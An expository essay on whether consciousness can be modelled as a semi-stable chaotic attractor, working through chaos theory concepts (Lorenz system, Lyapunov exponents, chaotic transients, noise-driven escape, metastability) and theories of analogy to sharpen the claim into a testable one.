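# Can consciousness be modelled as a semi-stable chaotic attractor, and how could the idea be tested?

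## The claim and the mathematics needed to state it

Chaos theory is the mathematics of systems, such as the weather, that follow exact rules but cannot be predicted far ahead. Its best-known object is the chaotic attractor, a pattern of motion that stays within limits, never repeats exactly, and draws in nearby states. Since at least the 1990s, some psychologists, neuroscientists and science writers have proposed that consciousness is a chaotic attractor or behaves like one.

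The American psychologist Allan Combs (1942–2025) stated the claim most plainly when he proposed, in *Consciousness* (1995), that "a state of consciousness is a chaotic attractor". He started from the work of Charles Tart, a psychologist who in the 1970s described waking, dreaming and intoxication as separate systems of mental functions (memory, perception, sense of self and so on) that hold one another in place. Combs thought attractors explained how the functions do this. On this view, people "fall" asleep because they tip into the attractor's basin, whose slope is steep after a sleepless night and shallow after too much coffee. Within a state, moods, thoughts and memories interact as temperature, wind and pressure do in weather. Closer To Truth's *Combs’s Chaotic Attractor and Autopoietic Systems*, which summarises a chapter Combs published in 2022, adds that each person's pattern is distinctive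 enough to serve as a signature, and that the system can shift to a new attractor after a period of instability.

Other writers use the same vocabulary for different claims. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Landgrebe and Smith hold that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment. This makes chaos a precondition of consciousness but leaves open what consciousness is. *Nonlinear Continuum of States and Intuitionistic Flows in a Cognitive Space* (2025) suggests only that chaos "might correspond to the unpredictability of thought patterns". Some online discussions describe the brain as moving among many chaotic attractors, with outside stimuli nudging it from one to the next.

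The idea is appealing because experience seems to share several features with a chaotic attractor. Experience stays within a familiar range, and people wake up each morning recognisably themselves, yet no moment exactly repeats an earlier one. A smell or a stray word can redirect a train of thought. Experience also disappears in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic and then returns. Whether a chaotic attractor has all these features depends on definitions, and writers on the subject have often been careless with them. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) criticised a "semi-mystical reverence" for chaos, and extreme conclusions from limited data even in the work of Walter Freeman, the neuroscientist who led some of the earliest searches for chaos in the brain.

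### State space, attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of some quantities and a rule for how they change. Its state space is the set of all its possible states, each represented by a point. The state of a swinging pendulum, for example, is given by two numbers, its angle and its velocity. As the state changes over time, it traces a path called a trajectory. If the rule is deterministic, the present state fixes everything that follows. Lorenz (1963) points out in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that a trajectory that returns exactly to an earlier point must therefore repeat itself from then on. So a deterministic system that never repeats can come close to its earlier states, but it cannot return to any of them exactly.

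The first difficulty in modelling consciousness this way is choosing the quantities. In *Nonlinear Dynamics in Psychophysiology*, Klonowski proposed a state space for the brain with six groups of variables: inputs, memory, operational memory, emotional state, state of consciousness, and outputs. He conceded that physiologists cannot yet say which specific variables belong in each group, least of all in those for emotion and consciousness. Combs's version has the same gap, since its components include "sense of humour", which has no units.

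The simplest thing a trajectory can do is stop at a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A pendulum with friction does this when it ends up hanging straight down. A pendulum clock settles into a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats and returns to after a small push. Fixed points and limit cycles like these are attractors. *Chaos in continuous-time dynamical systems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Warwick, defines an attractor as a set with three properties: a trajectory that starts in the set stays there, trajectories that start close enough approach it, and no smaller part of the set has both these properties. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up on the attractor. Many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin, so where such a system ends up depends on where it started.

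A system on an attractor stays there for all time unless something pushes its state across the edge of the basin or the rule itself changes, so a model of consciousness as an attractor must explain how consciousness ends every night. Noise, meaning random influences that the rule leaves out, can push the state across the edge. Changes to the rule work through its parameters, the numbers that stay fixed while the state moves. A bifurcation occurs when a parameter crosses a value at which the kind of behaviour changes, for example when a fixed point loses its stability. A loud sound in the bedroom acts on the state of a sleeper's brain, whereas an anaesthetic that strengthens inhibition between neurons acts more like a change of parameter. The next section discusses which of these ways of losing an attractor, if any, the word "semi-stable" should cover.

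### Chaos in the Lorenz system

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a simple set of equations whose solutions never settle down. Lorenz took a model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, and cut it to three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

With σ = 10 and b = 8/3, the behaviour depends on r, which measures how strongly heating drives the fluid. Below r = 1, every trajectory ends at the origin, where the fluid is still. Above r = 1, two new fixed points appear, one for steady circulation in each direction, and they remain stable up to r ≈ 24.7. Below that value, for instance at r = 21, a trajectory can still move chaotically for some time before it settles on one of them. At r = 28, the value Lorenz used, a trajectory circles one of the two points for a while, then crosses over and circles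 the other, and it keeps switching between them forever without a repeating pattern. Stronger heating can also end the chaos. Lecture notes from Harvard University list ranges of larger r in which the attractor is a single periodic orbit, including everything above about 214.

The Warwick notes define chaos as aperiodic long-term behaviour in a deterministic system with sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, puts a number on the sensitivity. Start two copies of the system a tiny distance d(0) apart, and let d(t) be the distance between them at time t. Then λ is the long-run average of

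(1/t) ln( d(t) / d(0) )

for an infinitesimally small d(0). The smallness matters. On a bounded attractor two trajectories can get no further apart than the attractor is wide, so for any ordinary starting gap the growth eventually stops and the average sinks towards zero. The procedure that Venturi, in *Lyapunov exponents*, sets out avoids this by following infinitesimal separations along a trajectory, rescaling them at intervals, and adding up the logarithms of the growth.

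*Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* (Sprott, 2005) gives λ = 0.9056 for the Lorenz system at r = 28. A small error therefore grows roughly as e^(0.9056t), becoming a thousand times larger in about 7.6 time units (ln 1000 / 0.9056). Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only those 7.6 units, and the next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount. In the Warwick example, two runs that start 10⁻¹⁵ apart differ by an amount of order one after about 38 units, while x, y and z stay within a few tens of zero throughout.

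Growth and confinement can coexist because the motion stretches and folds, much as a baker kneads dough. Stretching separates neighbouring states, and folding brings distant parts of the attractor close together. A system with three variables has three Lyapunov exponents, and Sprott's other two values are 0 and −14.57. The three add up to −13.67, which is the rate at which the Lorenz equations shrink volumes in state space. After one time unit, a small blob of starting states keeps about a millionth of its volume, even though it grows about two and a half times longer in one direction.

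At a stable fixed point, all the Lyapunov exponents are negative. A stable limit cycle has one exponent of zero and the rest negative. The zero exponent belongs to the direction along the cycle, where two copies of the system that start slightly apart stay slightly apart. The edge of chaos is the boundary between regular and chaotic dynamics, where the largest exponent, λ, is zero. Because λ is also zero for an ordinary limit cycle, a value near zero does not by itself show that a system is at the edge of chaos.

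λ also has no meaning without a measure of distance. *Nonlinear Continuum of States and Intuitionistic Flows in a Cognitive Space* acknowledges that its space of mental states would typically need more geometry, such as a metric, before anyone could analyse chaos in it. A test of the claim has to begin with brain signals because they have units, whereas there is no agreed unit for the distance between two thoughts.

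### Chaotic, strange and random

Recognisable form, unpredictability and the absence of exact repetition are not sufficient for chaos, although Combs took them to be "exactly what defines a chaotic system". A theorem by Lorenz gives this view some support. He proved that a bounded deterministic trajectory is unstable if it keeps returning close to its own past but never falls into even approximate repetition. Unstable here means that some neighbouring trajectories, however close they start, eventually part from it. If experience were deterministic and unrepeating in this sense, small causes would sometimes have large effects. But the theorem does not establish how fast the trajectories separate, and chaos requires exponential separation. Nor does the theorem cover quasi-periodic motion, which combines rhythms whose periods have no common multiple. The tides, for example, never repeat exactly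 but are not chaotic.

Grebogi, Ott and colleagues (1984), in *Strange attractors that are not chaotic*, showed that strangeness and chaos can occur separately. They used "strange" for an attractor's shape, roughly a fractal that cannot be made from a finite number of smooth pieces, and "chaotic" for a positive Lyapunov exponent. The logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), has chaotic attractors that consist of line segments, so they are not strange. Their example of a strange attractor that is not chaotic was the map x → 2a tanh(x) cos θ, in which the angle θ advances at every step by an irrational fraction of a full turn. With a = 1.5 the attractor is strange, but the exponent for x, computed over 33,000 steps, was −1.059. Neighbouring values of x therefore converge, and the motion is not chaotic even though it never repeats.

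It is debatable how much this matters for brains. When Grebogi and colleagues let x feed back on the angle, even with a strength of one ten-thousandth, periodic or chaotic motion replaced the strange nonchaotic attractor. They conjectured that such attractors hardly ever occur outside systems with two independent driving rhythms. A later review, *Strange Nonchaotic Attractors*, calls them somewhat exotic but "not all that rare", and adds that they look much like chaotic ones by eye. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion, since the Warwick notes call every attractor with a positive exponent strange. It is better to keep the 1984 distinction between "strange" and "chaotic", because a fractal-looking plot of brain activity is then not taken as proof of chaos.

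Randomness is the more serious competitor. Chaotic motion can look haphazard, but it is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same subsequent history (*Chaos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Suppose a pendulum with friction is kept moving by random gusts in a draughty room. Its swings stay small, never repeat exactly, and can't be forecast for long. Yet two such pendulums in identical gusts end up swinging together, whatever their starting positions, so λ is negative. Most of the introspective case for chaos fits this pendulum just as well. The exception is sensitivity, as when a stray word redirects a train of thought, but a system with several ordinary attractors also responds dramatically to a small push if it is near the edge of a basin.

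Kanaka Rajan, one of 14 researchers whom the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter asked about control of the brain, pointed out that neural activity seems more consistent with high-dimensional chaos, which involves many variables, than with anything like the three-variable Lorenz attractor. Rajan added that neural circuits can reduce their own chaos when an animal attends to sensory input.

### Level, content and responsiveness

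The word "consciousness" can refer to level or to content. Level is whether, and to what degree, someone is conscious. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (2026) gives non-REM sleep and anaesthesia as states that lack awareness, and requires any theory to account for such differences and for how the brain controls them. Content is what a person experiences at a given moment, such as a smell or a face. Combs's mental weather describes content, while the observation that consciousness comes and goes concerns level, and an argument about one does not carry over to the other. Combs also counted dreamless sleep as a state of consciousness, and treated every such state as a chaotic attractor. On that reading, being on a chaotic attractor cannot distinguish a conscious brain from an unconscious one.

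Responsiveness is outward reaction to commands or stimuli. Experimenters can check it directly, but it can disappear while experience continues, as in dreams. People woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams too, so even this textbook example of absent consciousness may include experience.

Three drugs recur in the experiments because they affect level, content and responsiveness differently. Propofol, a common general anaesthetic, strengthens inhibition between neurons. People given surgical doses usually stop responding and later recall no experience. Ketamine blocks one class of receptors for the excitatory transmitter glutamate, and can leave people unresponsive while they have vivid, dreamlike experiences. LSD, a psychedelic that acts mainly through serotonin receptors, greatly changes the content of experience while people remain awake and able to answer questions.

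The recordings differ chiefly in how close the sensors are to the neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields they produce outside the head. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, in human patients usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Local field potentials are voltages measured by electrodes inside the tissue, and they reflect the combined activity of the cells around each electrode's tip. Even a dense array records at most thousands of signals from the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, so no recording captures the brain's full state. Every published λ for a brain is therefore an estimate for a model or reconstruction that researchers built from a small sample of its activity.

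## Choosing a precise meaning for a semi-stable chaotic attractor

"Semi-stable chaotic attractor" is not a standard term. In mathematics, "semi-stable" or "half-stable" usually describes a limit cycle that trajectories approach on one side and leave on the other, and such a cycle is not chaotic. People who apply the word to consciousness seem to mean, more loosely, a pattern that normally persists but sometimes breaks down. Several established ideas fit that description. They differ in how long the pattern lasts, how noise affects it and whether it returns by itself, so testing the claim requires choosing one.

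### The half-stable limit cycle

Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call an isolated closed curve semi-stable if nearby trajectories spiral towards it on one side and away from it on the other. The usual example gives a point's distance r from the origin and its angle θ:

dr/dt = r(1 − r)²

dθ/dt = 1

The circle r = 1 is a limit cycle. Because (1 − r)² is positive both inside and outside it, r increases on both sides. A trajectory that starts inside approaches the circle, but the gap shrinks only as 1/t, much more slowly than the exponential approach to an ordinary limit cycle. A trajectory that starts outside, however close to the circle, goes to infinity.

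This cycle is periodic, and both its Lyapunov exponents are zero. No fixed rule under which only two variables change smoothly in time can produce chaos. The cycle is also fragile. Adding a small constant ε, so that dr/dt = r[(1 − r)² + ε], removes the cycle if ε is positive and splits it into two if ε is negative, a stable one just inside r = 1 and an unstable one just outside. McKenna, in *Calculating a Locus of Saddle-Node Bifurcations of Periodics with AUTO*, works through a mirror-image example, dr/dt = r(r(b − r) − c), whose half-stable cycle attracts from outside and exists only when c = b²/4. With b = 1, this cycle exists only at c = 0.25. At c = 0.24 the system has two cycles, at radii 0.4 and 0.6, and at c = 0.26 every trajectory ends at rest.

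Fragile mechanisms can exist in biology. Magnasco (2022), in *Robustness and Flexibility of Neural Function through Dynamical Criticality*, describes several neural systems that seem to operate at a bifurcation. One is the goldfish circuit that holds the eye at whatever angle it has reached. To do this, the circuit needs a direction in state space that is neither stable nor unstable. Drugs upset this balance and made the eye's central rest position either stable or unstable. Magnasco concludes that a feedback mechanism must keep such a circuit tuned. A half-stable model of consciousness would need a similar mechanism, and it would still respond wrongly to disturbance, because any small disturbance in the unstable direction would end consciousness permanently.

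The behaviour just after the cycle disappears is more useful, because a system can linger near a pattern that is no longer an attractor. For small positive ε, trajectories still slow down near r = 1 and take about π/√ε time units to pass, or about 31 units at ε = 0.01. Kartofelev (2024) calls this bottleneck a "ghost" in *Classification of bifurcations in 2-D systems*.

### Milnor's definition of an attractor

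The usual definition requires an attractor to draw in every trajectory that starts close enough to it. The American mathematician John Milnor thought this too strict. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, proposed two weaker conditions for a closed set A:

1. The starting states that end up on A have positive measure, meaning that a state picked at random has some chance of being one of them.
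2. No smaller closed set inside A attracts the same starting states, give or take a set of measure zero.

Neither condition constrains how the system behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of A. Milnor's simplest example is a point on a circle that moves by the rule θ → θ + 1 − cos θ. Every trajectory converges to θ = 0, but a tiny push from 0 in the positive direction sends the point all the way round the circle before it returns.

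Another of Milnor's examples is closer to a literal semi-stable chaotic attractor than anything else in the literature discussed here. Under the map x → 2x² − 1, almost every starting point between −1 and 1 eventually visits every part of that interval, whereas every point outside it goes to infinity. The motion inside is chaotic, with λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per step, and he calls the interval "an unstable minimal attractor". The map is the logistic map x → rx(1 − x) at r = 4 in different coordinates. Like the half-stable cycle, the example is fragile, because it needs r to be exactly 4. It also attracts nothing from outside the interval.

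Milnor's definition also admits attractors with riddled basins. *The occurrence of riddled basins and blowout bifurcations* (2021) defines a basin as riddled if every disk, however small, contains a positive measure of states that go elsewhere. In such a basin, no measurement of finite precision could show whether a given state would stay. Riddled basins usually depend on special symmetry, and *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024), a study of simple neuron models, notes that they rarely occur in practice.

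Ashwin and Timme, in *Unstable Attractors*, went further and proved that almost every state near an attractor can leave its neighbourhood. Their system was a network of oscillators that send one another delayed pulses, roughly as neurons do. Large regions of its state space collapse exactly onto trajectories leading to the attractor, so distant states can reach the attractor even though nearby ones leave. These attractors survive small changes in how the oscillators respond to pulses, so they are more robust than the half-stable cycle. The attractors in the proof are periodic, though, so it does not establish that chaotic attractors can behave this way.

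Milnor's definition is a good way to decide what counts as an attractor. But it is too permissive to serve as a model of consciousness, because it implies nothing about how long a system stays near the attractor under noise or how it responds to a perturbation.

### Chaotic transients

Changing a parameter can also destroy a chaotic attractor. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke studied how chaos in a one-dimensional map suddenly widens or vanishes (1982), and traced such changes to collisions between a chaotic attractor and an unstable periodic orbit, which they called crises (1983). In a boundary crisis, the attractor touches the edge of its own basin, and both disappear. They leave behind a chaotic saddle, a set of states from which motion would stay chaotic forever. The set has zero volume, so a typical trajectory follows it only temporarily, in what is called a chaotic transient, before leaving.

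The logistic map has a boundary crisis at r = 4. For r up to 4, the map's maximum value is r/4, which is at most 1, so a trajectory that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. Just above r = 4, the map sends values of x near 1/2 above 1. The next step makes them negative, and they then diverge to minus infinity. The values that escape this way satisfy rx(1 − x) > 1. They form a gap around 1/2 of width √((r − 4)/r), which is about 0.05 at r = 4.01.

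The remaining question is how often a trajectory hits the gap. At r = 4, one can write x as (1 − cos φ)/2, and each step then doubles the angle φ. A typical trajectory spends equal time at all angles, which works out to a probability density of 2/π at x = 1/2. Multiplying the density by the width of the gap gives the approximate chance of escape at each step:

p ≈ (4/π) √((r − 4)/4r)

The mean lifetime is 1/p, or about 31 steps at r = 4.01 and 314 steps at r = 4.0001, so moving a hundred times closer to the crisis makes the transient last only ten times longer. This square-root scaling comes from the shape of the map, because raising a parabola slightly above a line opens a gap whose width grows as the square root of the rise. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent of −1/2 for the mean lifetime in the same way.

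Meanwhile, λ hardly changes. Each step still roughly doubles a small difference, so λ stays near ln 2 whether the chaos lasts forever (r = 4) or for 31 steps on average (r = 4.01). **A Lyapunov exponent therefore cannot show whether a chaotic state is permanent.**

λ is defined as a limit over infinite time, so it is not strictly defined for a state that ends. *Local characterization of transient chaos on finite times in open systems* (2020) avoids this problem by averaging over the trajectories that stay on the saddle. For a one-dimensional map, it also gives κ = λ(1 − D), where κ is the escape rate and D is the saddle's information dimension, a measure of how fully the saddle fills the line. At r = 4.01, κ is about 0.032, so D is about 0.95. For a single stretch of a trajectory, Jalan and colleagues use a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which averages the growth over that stretch and varies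 between stretches.

Individual lifetimes vary a lot. At r = 4.01, about half of all trajectories have escaped after 21 steps, while about 4% last more than 100. *Leaking Chaotic Systems* (2012) attributes this exponential decay to the saddle and notes that the escape rate does not depend on how the starting states were spread. A trajectory that has lasted 100 steps has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that has just begun. The ghost of the half-stable cycle produces a similar-looking delay, 31 time units at ε = 0.01, but every trajectory takes roughly the same time to get through it.

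The temporary chaos of the Lorenz system at r = 21 is also a chaotic transient, and such transients can occur for r between about 13.9 and 24.06. James and Ellen Yorke named this "metastable chaos" in 1979, and that is probably the nearest thing to an established term for what people mean by a semi-stable chaotic attractor.

Transients can also be very long. El Boustani and Destexhe (2009), in *Does brain activity stem from high-dimensional chaotic dynamics?*, point out that chaos in networks of spiking neurons may be only a transient that is indistinguishable from an attractor in simulations. Its lifetime can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In a network as large as a brain, such a transient might outlast the animal, in which case no experiment could distinguish it from an attractor.

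### Escape caused by noise

Noise can end a state even when the rule alone would preserve it. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the standard case in 1940. Picture a ball in a valley, jostled by random kicks, with a hill between it and the next valley. If friction is strong, the ball's position follows dx/dt = −V′(x) plus noise of strength D, where V(x) is the height of the landscape. For weak noise, the mean time to get over the hill is approximately

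τ ≈ 2π / √(V″(a)|V″(b)|) × exp(ΔV/D)

Here a is the bottom of the valley, b is the top of the hill, ΔV is the difference in height, and the V″ terms measure how sharply the landscape curves at those two points.

The mean wait depends mainly on the exponential of the hill's height divided by the noise strength. For the landscape V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, the hill is 0.25 high. Noise of strength 0.05 gives a mean wait of about 660 time units, and halving the noise raises it to about 98,000. The ball never leaves without noise, but a trajectory of the logistic map at r = 4.01 does. Both mechanisms produce random, roughly exponential waiting times, so we could not tell them apart from waiting times alone.

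Chaotic attractors usually have no landscape V, but a similar formula holds for weak noise, with an "activation barrier" in place of the hill. *Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors* (2009) calculates such barriers for simple maps, including the logistic map, and checks them against simulations. The argument doesn't require the attractor to be chaotic, so someone who models consciousness this way has to show chaos separately.

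Real systems can fluctuate while close to a crisis. Olmi and Politi (2025), in *Crisis in time-dependent dynamical systems*, studied the Hénon map, a two-variable relative of the logistic map, whose attractor has a crisis when a parameter *a* reaches 1.4269. They let *a* fluctuate at random by up to 0.03 around its average. Escapes began once the average reached 1.366, when *a* never rose above 1.396. The system therefore escaped even though *a* never took a value that would have allowed escape if held constant. Similarly, a brain model with its parameters fixed at their present values could badly overstate how stable the brain's state is.

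### Chaotic itinerancy and heteroclinic sequences

The ideas so far concern one state and its loss. Two others describe a system that keeps moving through a series of temporary states.

The mathematical scientist Ichiro Tsuda helped develop the first, chaotic itinerancy, around 1990. A system with many variables approaches a fairly orderly pattern, stays near it for a time, leaves through a stretch of more disordered chaos, and then approaches another. Tsuda calls the orderly patterns "attractor ruins". They attract the system from most directions, but the system can still leave them. Tsuda and the physicist Kunihiko Kaneko have suggested that some of them are attractors in Milnor's sense. The whole process can take place on a single permanent attractor, so "semi-stable" describes the ruins rather than the larger attractor. Chaotic itinerancy still has no agreed mathematical definition, which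 makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

The physicist Mikhail Rabinovich and colleagues developed a more exact alternative based on heteroclinic sequences. A saddle is a state that attracts along some directions and repels along others. In a heteroclinic sequence, the path out of one saddle leads into the next. If attraction is strong enough relative to repulsion, trajectories stay in a narrow channel that passes the saddles in order. The connections between saddles normally break when the rule changes slightly, but symmetry or other constraints can preserve them. A classic example is a model of three competing species, in which each dominates for a while and then gives way to the next.

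If noise keeps the system a small distance η from the exact path into a saddle, and deviations along the exit grow at rate g, the system leaves after a time of roughly (1/g) ln(1/η). Reducing the noise a thousandfold adds about 6.9/g to the stay, whereas in Kramers's problem it would multiply the stay by an enormous factor. In an attracting heteroclinic cycle, visits to each saddle get longer each time round if there is no noise, but cluster around a typical length if there is some.

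*Dissipation and spontaneous symmetry breaking in brain dynamics* reports patterns in the cortex of rabbits and cats that form within a few milliseconds and last for 80 to 120 milliseconds. A heteroclinic model with g = 70 per second and η = 0.001 would give stays of about 100 milliseconds. I think this match is weak evidence for the heteroclinic model, because g can be chosen freely and the paper explains the same patterns with a model based on quantum field theory.

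A heteroclinic sequence also need not be chaotic. It can pass through the same saddles in the same order every time, so anyone who uses one to model thought may have to stop calling the model chaotic.

### Weak chaos near the edge

"Semi-stable" might instead mean that the chaos is weak, with λ positive but close to zero. Small disturbances then grow slowly, which could let the brain respond to an input without immediately losing track of it. Some analyses of waking cortex support this account.

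Weak chaos describes the motion on an attractor, not how long the attractor lasts. A system with a Lyapunov exponent of λ = 0.01 may stay chaotic forever, whereas the logistic map at r = 4.01 is strongly chaotic but its trajectories soon escape. Weak chaos and a limited lifetime occur together only if the state also breaks down at the edge of chaos, which depends on the system.

Magnasco distinguishes the edge of chaos from other kinds of criticality, including being close to many bifurcations at once, where crossing one may lead to a different orderly behaviour rather than to chaos. On Magnasco's account, the useful position is close enough to a bifurcation to cross it quickly. A finding that the brain is "critical" therefore does not by itself support weak chaos.

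### Several meanings of "metastable"

Many neuroscientists would call all this metastability, but that word has several meanings too. In physics, a metastable state is long-lasting but not permanent, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point until something triggers freezing. Olmi and Politi use the word this way for part of a network of 2,000 oscillators. Some of the oscillators are synchronised, and the rest form an unsynchronised, chaotic "dust". When the dust makes up more than about 51.5% of the network, single oscillators occasionally leave it and join the synchronised group.

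The neuroscientist J. A. Scott Kelso uses "metastable" more narrowly, for systems whose attractors have disappeared but which still slow down where those attractors used to be, as in the ghost case. Others define it as how much the synchrony between brain regions varies over time. This measure is easy to compute, but a high score does not establish either of the other meanings, because synchrony that rises and falls at regular intervals would also score highly. The physical sense is the most useful here because it leaves open whether noise, a crisis or a changing parameter ends the state.

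### Attractors for a noisy, changing brain

All of this is hard to apply to brains, because an attractor is normally defined for a rule that never changes and a trajectory that runs forever. A brain constantly receives new input, its chemistry shifts over the day, and its neurons are noisy, so it may have no attractors by the ordinary definition.

Mathematicians address this with the pullback attractor. Suppose many copies of the system start in different states at some past time and receive exactly the same inputs. The pullback attractor at the present moment is the set of states that the copies converge on by now as the starting time is moved further back. Formally, it is a family of sets A(t) such that the system carries A(s) to A(t), and any bounded collection of states started at time s gets arbitrarily close to A(t) as s goes to minus infinity.

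For example, take dx/dt = t − x. Here x grows forever instead of settling down, but every copy that started long enough ago is now very close to t − 1. The pullback attractor at time t is therefore the single point t − 1, which moves as t increases. If the shared inputs include noise, the same construction gives a random attractor, which depends on the particular history of the noise.

This gives chaos a clear meaning in a driven system. For the pendulum in a draughty room, the random attractor is one moving point, because identical gusts bring all copies together. In a chaotic system, copies with identical inputs keep separating, and the attractor is a set of many states whose shape changes over time. Olmi and Politi's network has both behaviours under the same fluctuating input. An oscillator in the lockstep group has two negative exponents, while one in the dust has a positive exponent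 of about 0.02.

The new definition has a drawback when the noise has no maximum size, as in the usual Gaussian model. In the example of the ball with two valleys, two copies of the ball that start in different valleys but receive the same kicks will eventually converge. The random attractor is then a single moving point, and the valleys no longer count as separate attractors. If waking and sleep were like those valleys, the new definition would lose the distinction between them that it was meant to preserve.

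To keep the distinction, the definition must also require that the system settles into a state much faster than it leaves. This is metastability in the physical sense, with λ measured while the state lasts. Testing is still difficult because nobody can rerun a brain with the same internal noise. Repeating a stimulus fixes only the external input, so identical histories can be compared directly only in a model.

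### How the predictions differ

The table includes hysteresis, which occurs when a system changes state at one parameter value when the parameter rises and at another when it falls. The Lorenz system shows it over a small range of r. A system at rest at one of the steady-circulation points stays there as r rises until r ≈ 24.74, while a chaotic system stays chaotic as r slowly falls until r ≈ 24.06.

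| Reading | Time in the state | After a small disturbance | Effect of noise | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-stable cycle | Unlimited without noise | Slow return from one side, none from the other | Any amount eventually ends it | Not from the cycle alone, though it can mark one end of a hysteresis loop |
| Milnor attractor | Unlimited without noise | May return at once, after a detour, or never | Depends on the basin | No prediction |
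| Chaotic transient | Random, roughly exponential | Usually resumes, but may end early | Small unless the noise rivals the distance from the crisis | Yes, if the other state survives when the parameter is reversed |
| Noise-driven escape | Random, roughly exponential | Returns if still in the basin | Decisive: less noise means far longer stays | Yes, where two basins coexist |
| Chaotic itinerancy | Varied stays at many stops | Resumes the tour, perhaps at another stop | Not needed, but alters the route | Not required |
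| Heteroclinic sequence | Stays cluster around a typical length | Rejoins the channel | Less noise means slightly longer stays | Not required |
| Weak chaos | No limit implied | Small differences grow slowly | Can have large effects near the edge | Only if the transition at the edge is abrupt |

These predictions are for simple versions of each idea with fixed parameters, and a drifting parameter can change them a good deal. *Transient dynamics of the Lorenz system with a parameter drift* (2020) simulated many trajectories on the Lorenz attractor and began to lower r at time 800. Most stopped being chaotic at about the same time, with a few earlier or later, so the number still chaotic fell along an S-shaped curve rather than an exponential one. Which of the two fixed points a given trajectory ended on remained unpredictable.

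### Which readings suit consciousness

The best candidates for the level of consciousness are a chaotic transient and a chaotic attractor that noise can push the system out of. Both allow a state that is chaotic while it lasts, recovers from most small disturbances, and ends.

Neither works with fixed parameters, however, because the chance of leaving the waking state would then be constant. A person who had been awake for sixteen hours would be no more likely to fall asleep in the next ten minutes than one who had just got up, which is not how sleep works. Something has to change over the day and bring the waking state closer to a crisis or lower the barrier around it, much as the falling r does in the Lorenz simulations. Waking up also needs an explanation, since a trajectory that has left a chaotic saddle for a stable fixed point does not come back by itself.

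Both readings also assume that waking and unconsciousness are separate states with some kind of boundary between them. Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, leave open whether states of consciousness are discrete or shade into one another. If they shade into one another, describing them in terms of basins and escape is wrong, and weak chaos that varies smoothly with a parameter would be a better model.

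Chaotic itinerancy and heteroclinic sequences are better suited to modelling the content of consciousness, where one percept or thought gives way to another while the person stays awake. They do not explain why consciousness as a whole should disappear under an anaesthetic. A combined model could describe thoughts changing within a waking state that can itself be lost, but evidence for how thoughts change would not support the model's separate claim about losing the waking state.

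The most defensible version of the original phrase is therefore "a metastable chaotic state of a driven, noisy system". Anyone who claims that waking consciousness is such a state has to specify which brain variables are involved, show that λ is positive for them given their inputs, and show that the activity returns to this state after small disturbances but leaves it when consciousness is lost.

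## What turns the analogy into a claim that can fail

"A metastable chaotic state of a driven, noisy system" has a precise mathematical meaning, but people can still apply it to the mind so loosely that no observation would count against it. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how scientific analogies succeed and fail, and their work helps identify what the claim about consciousness still lacks.

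### What an analogy can carry over

In the 1960s, the British philosopher Mary Hesse introduced the standard terms for describing analogies. The positive analogy consists of the properties that two systems share, the negative analogy of those on which they differ, and the neutral analogy of those not yet known to be shared or different. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model aeroplane has the same ratio of wing length to tail length as the real one (positive) but is made of wood (negative).

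Consciousness and chaotic attractors both stay within a range, never exactly repeat, and can be lost. One difference is that a chaotic system has a defined state space, while experience has none that anyone agrees on. We don't yet know whether consciousness shows exponential separation of nearby states, the property that makes a system chaotic. Anyone who argues that consciousness must be chaotic because it is bounded and never repeats is therefore inferring an unconfirmed similarity from two known ones.

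The strength of such an inference depends on how the properties are causally related. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, quotes Hesse's discussion of whether human life on Earth is a reason to expect human life on the Moon. Hesse thought the argument would be strong if the properties the two bodies share help cause human life on Earth, and weak if the Moon's differences tend to prevent it. In the Lorenz system, stretching and folding produce both the lack of repetition and the exponential separation. But in the pendulum kept moving by random gusts, the gusts alone prevent repetition, and neighbouring trajectories converge. Lack of repetition can therefore arise without exponential separation, the property we want to infer.

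Norton doubts that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each inference needs a particular fact that covers both systems. Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon from its moving shadows, and was right because high ground blocks sunlight there as it does on Earth. The Moon's depressions also resemble seas, but no comparable fact about water applied to both places, and the Moon has no seas. For consciousness, the fact would have to be something like "the brain activity behind experience has a positive Lyapunov exponent". The analogy can give researchers a reason to look for a positive exponent, but they still have to measure it.

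The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that a good analogy carries over relations between things rather than their individual attributes. People who compare an atom to the solar system mean that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner called a comparison based only on shared attributes, such as a sunflower that looks like the sun, a "mere appearance" match. People also favour relations that depend on one another. They carry over "more massive than" because it is tied to attraction and orbiting, but leave out "hotter than" because it isn't. These connections lead to predictions that could be wrong. If a weaker attraction would move a planet further from the sun, a weaker attraction should also move an electron further from the nucleus.

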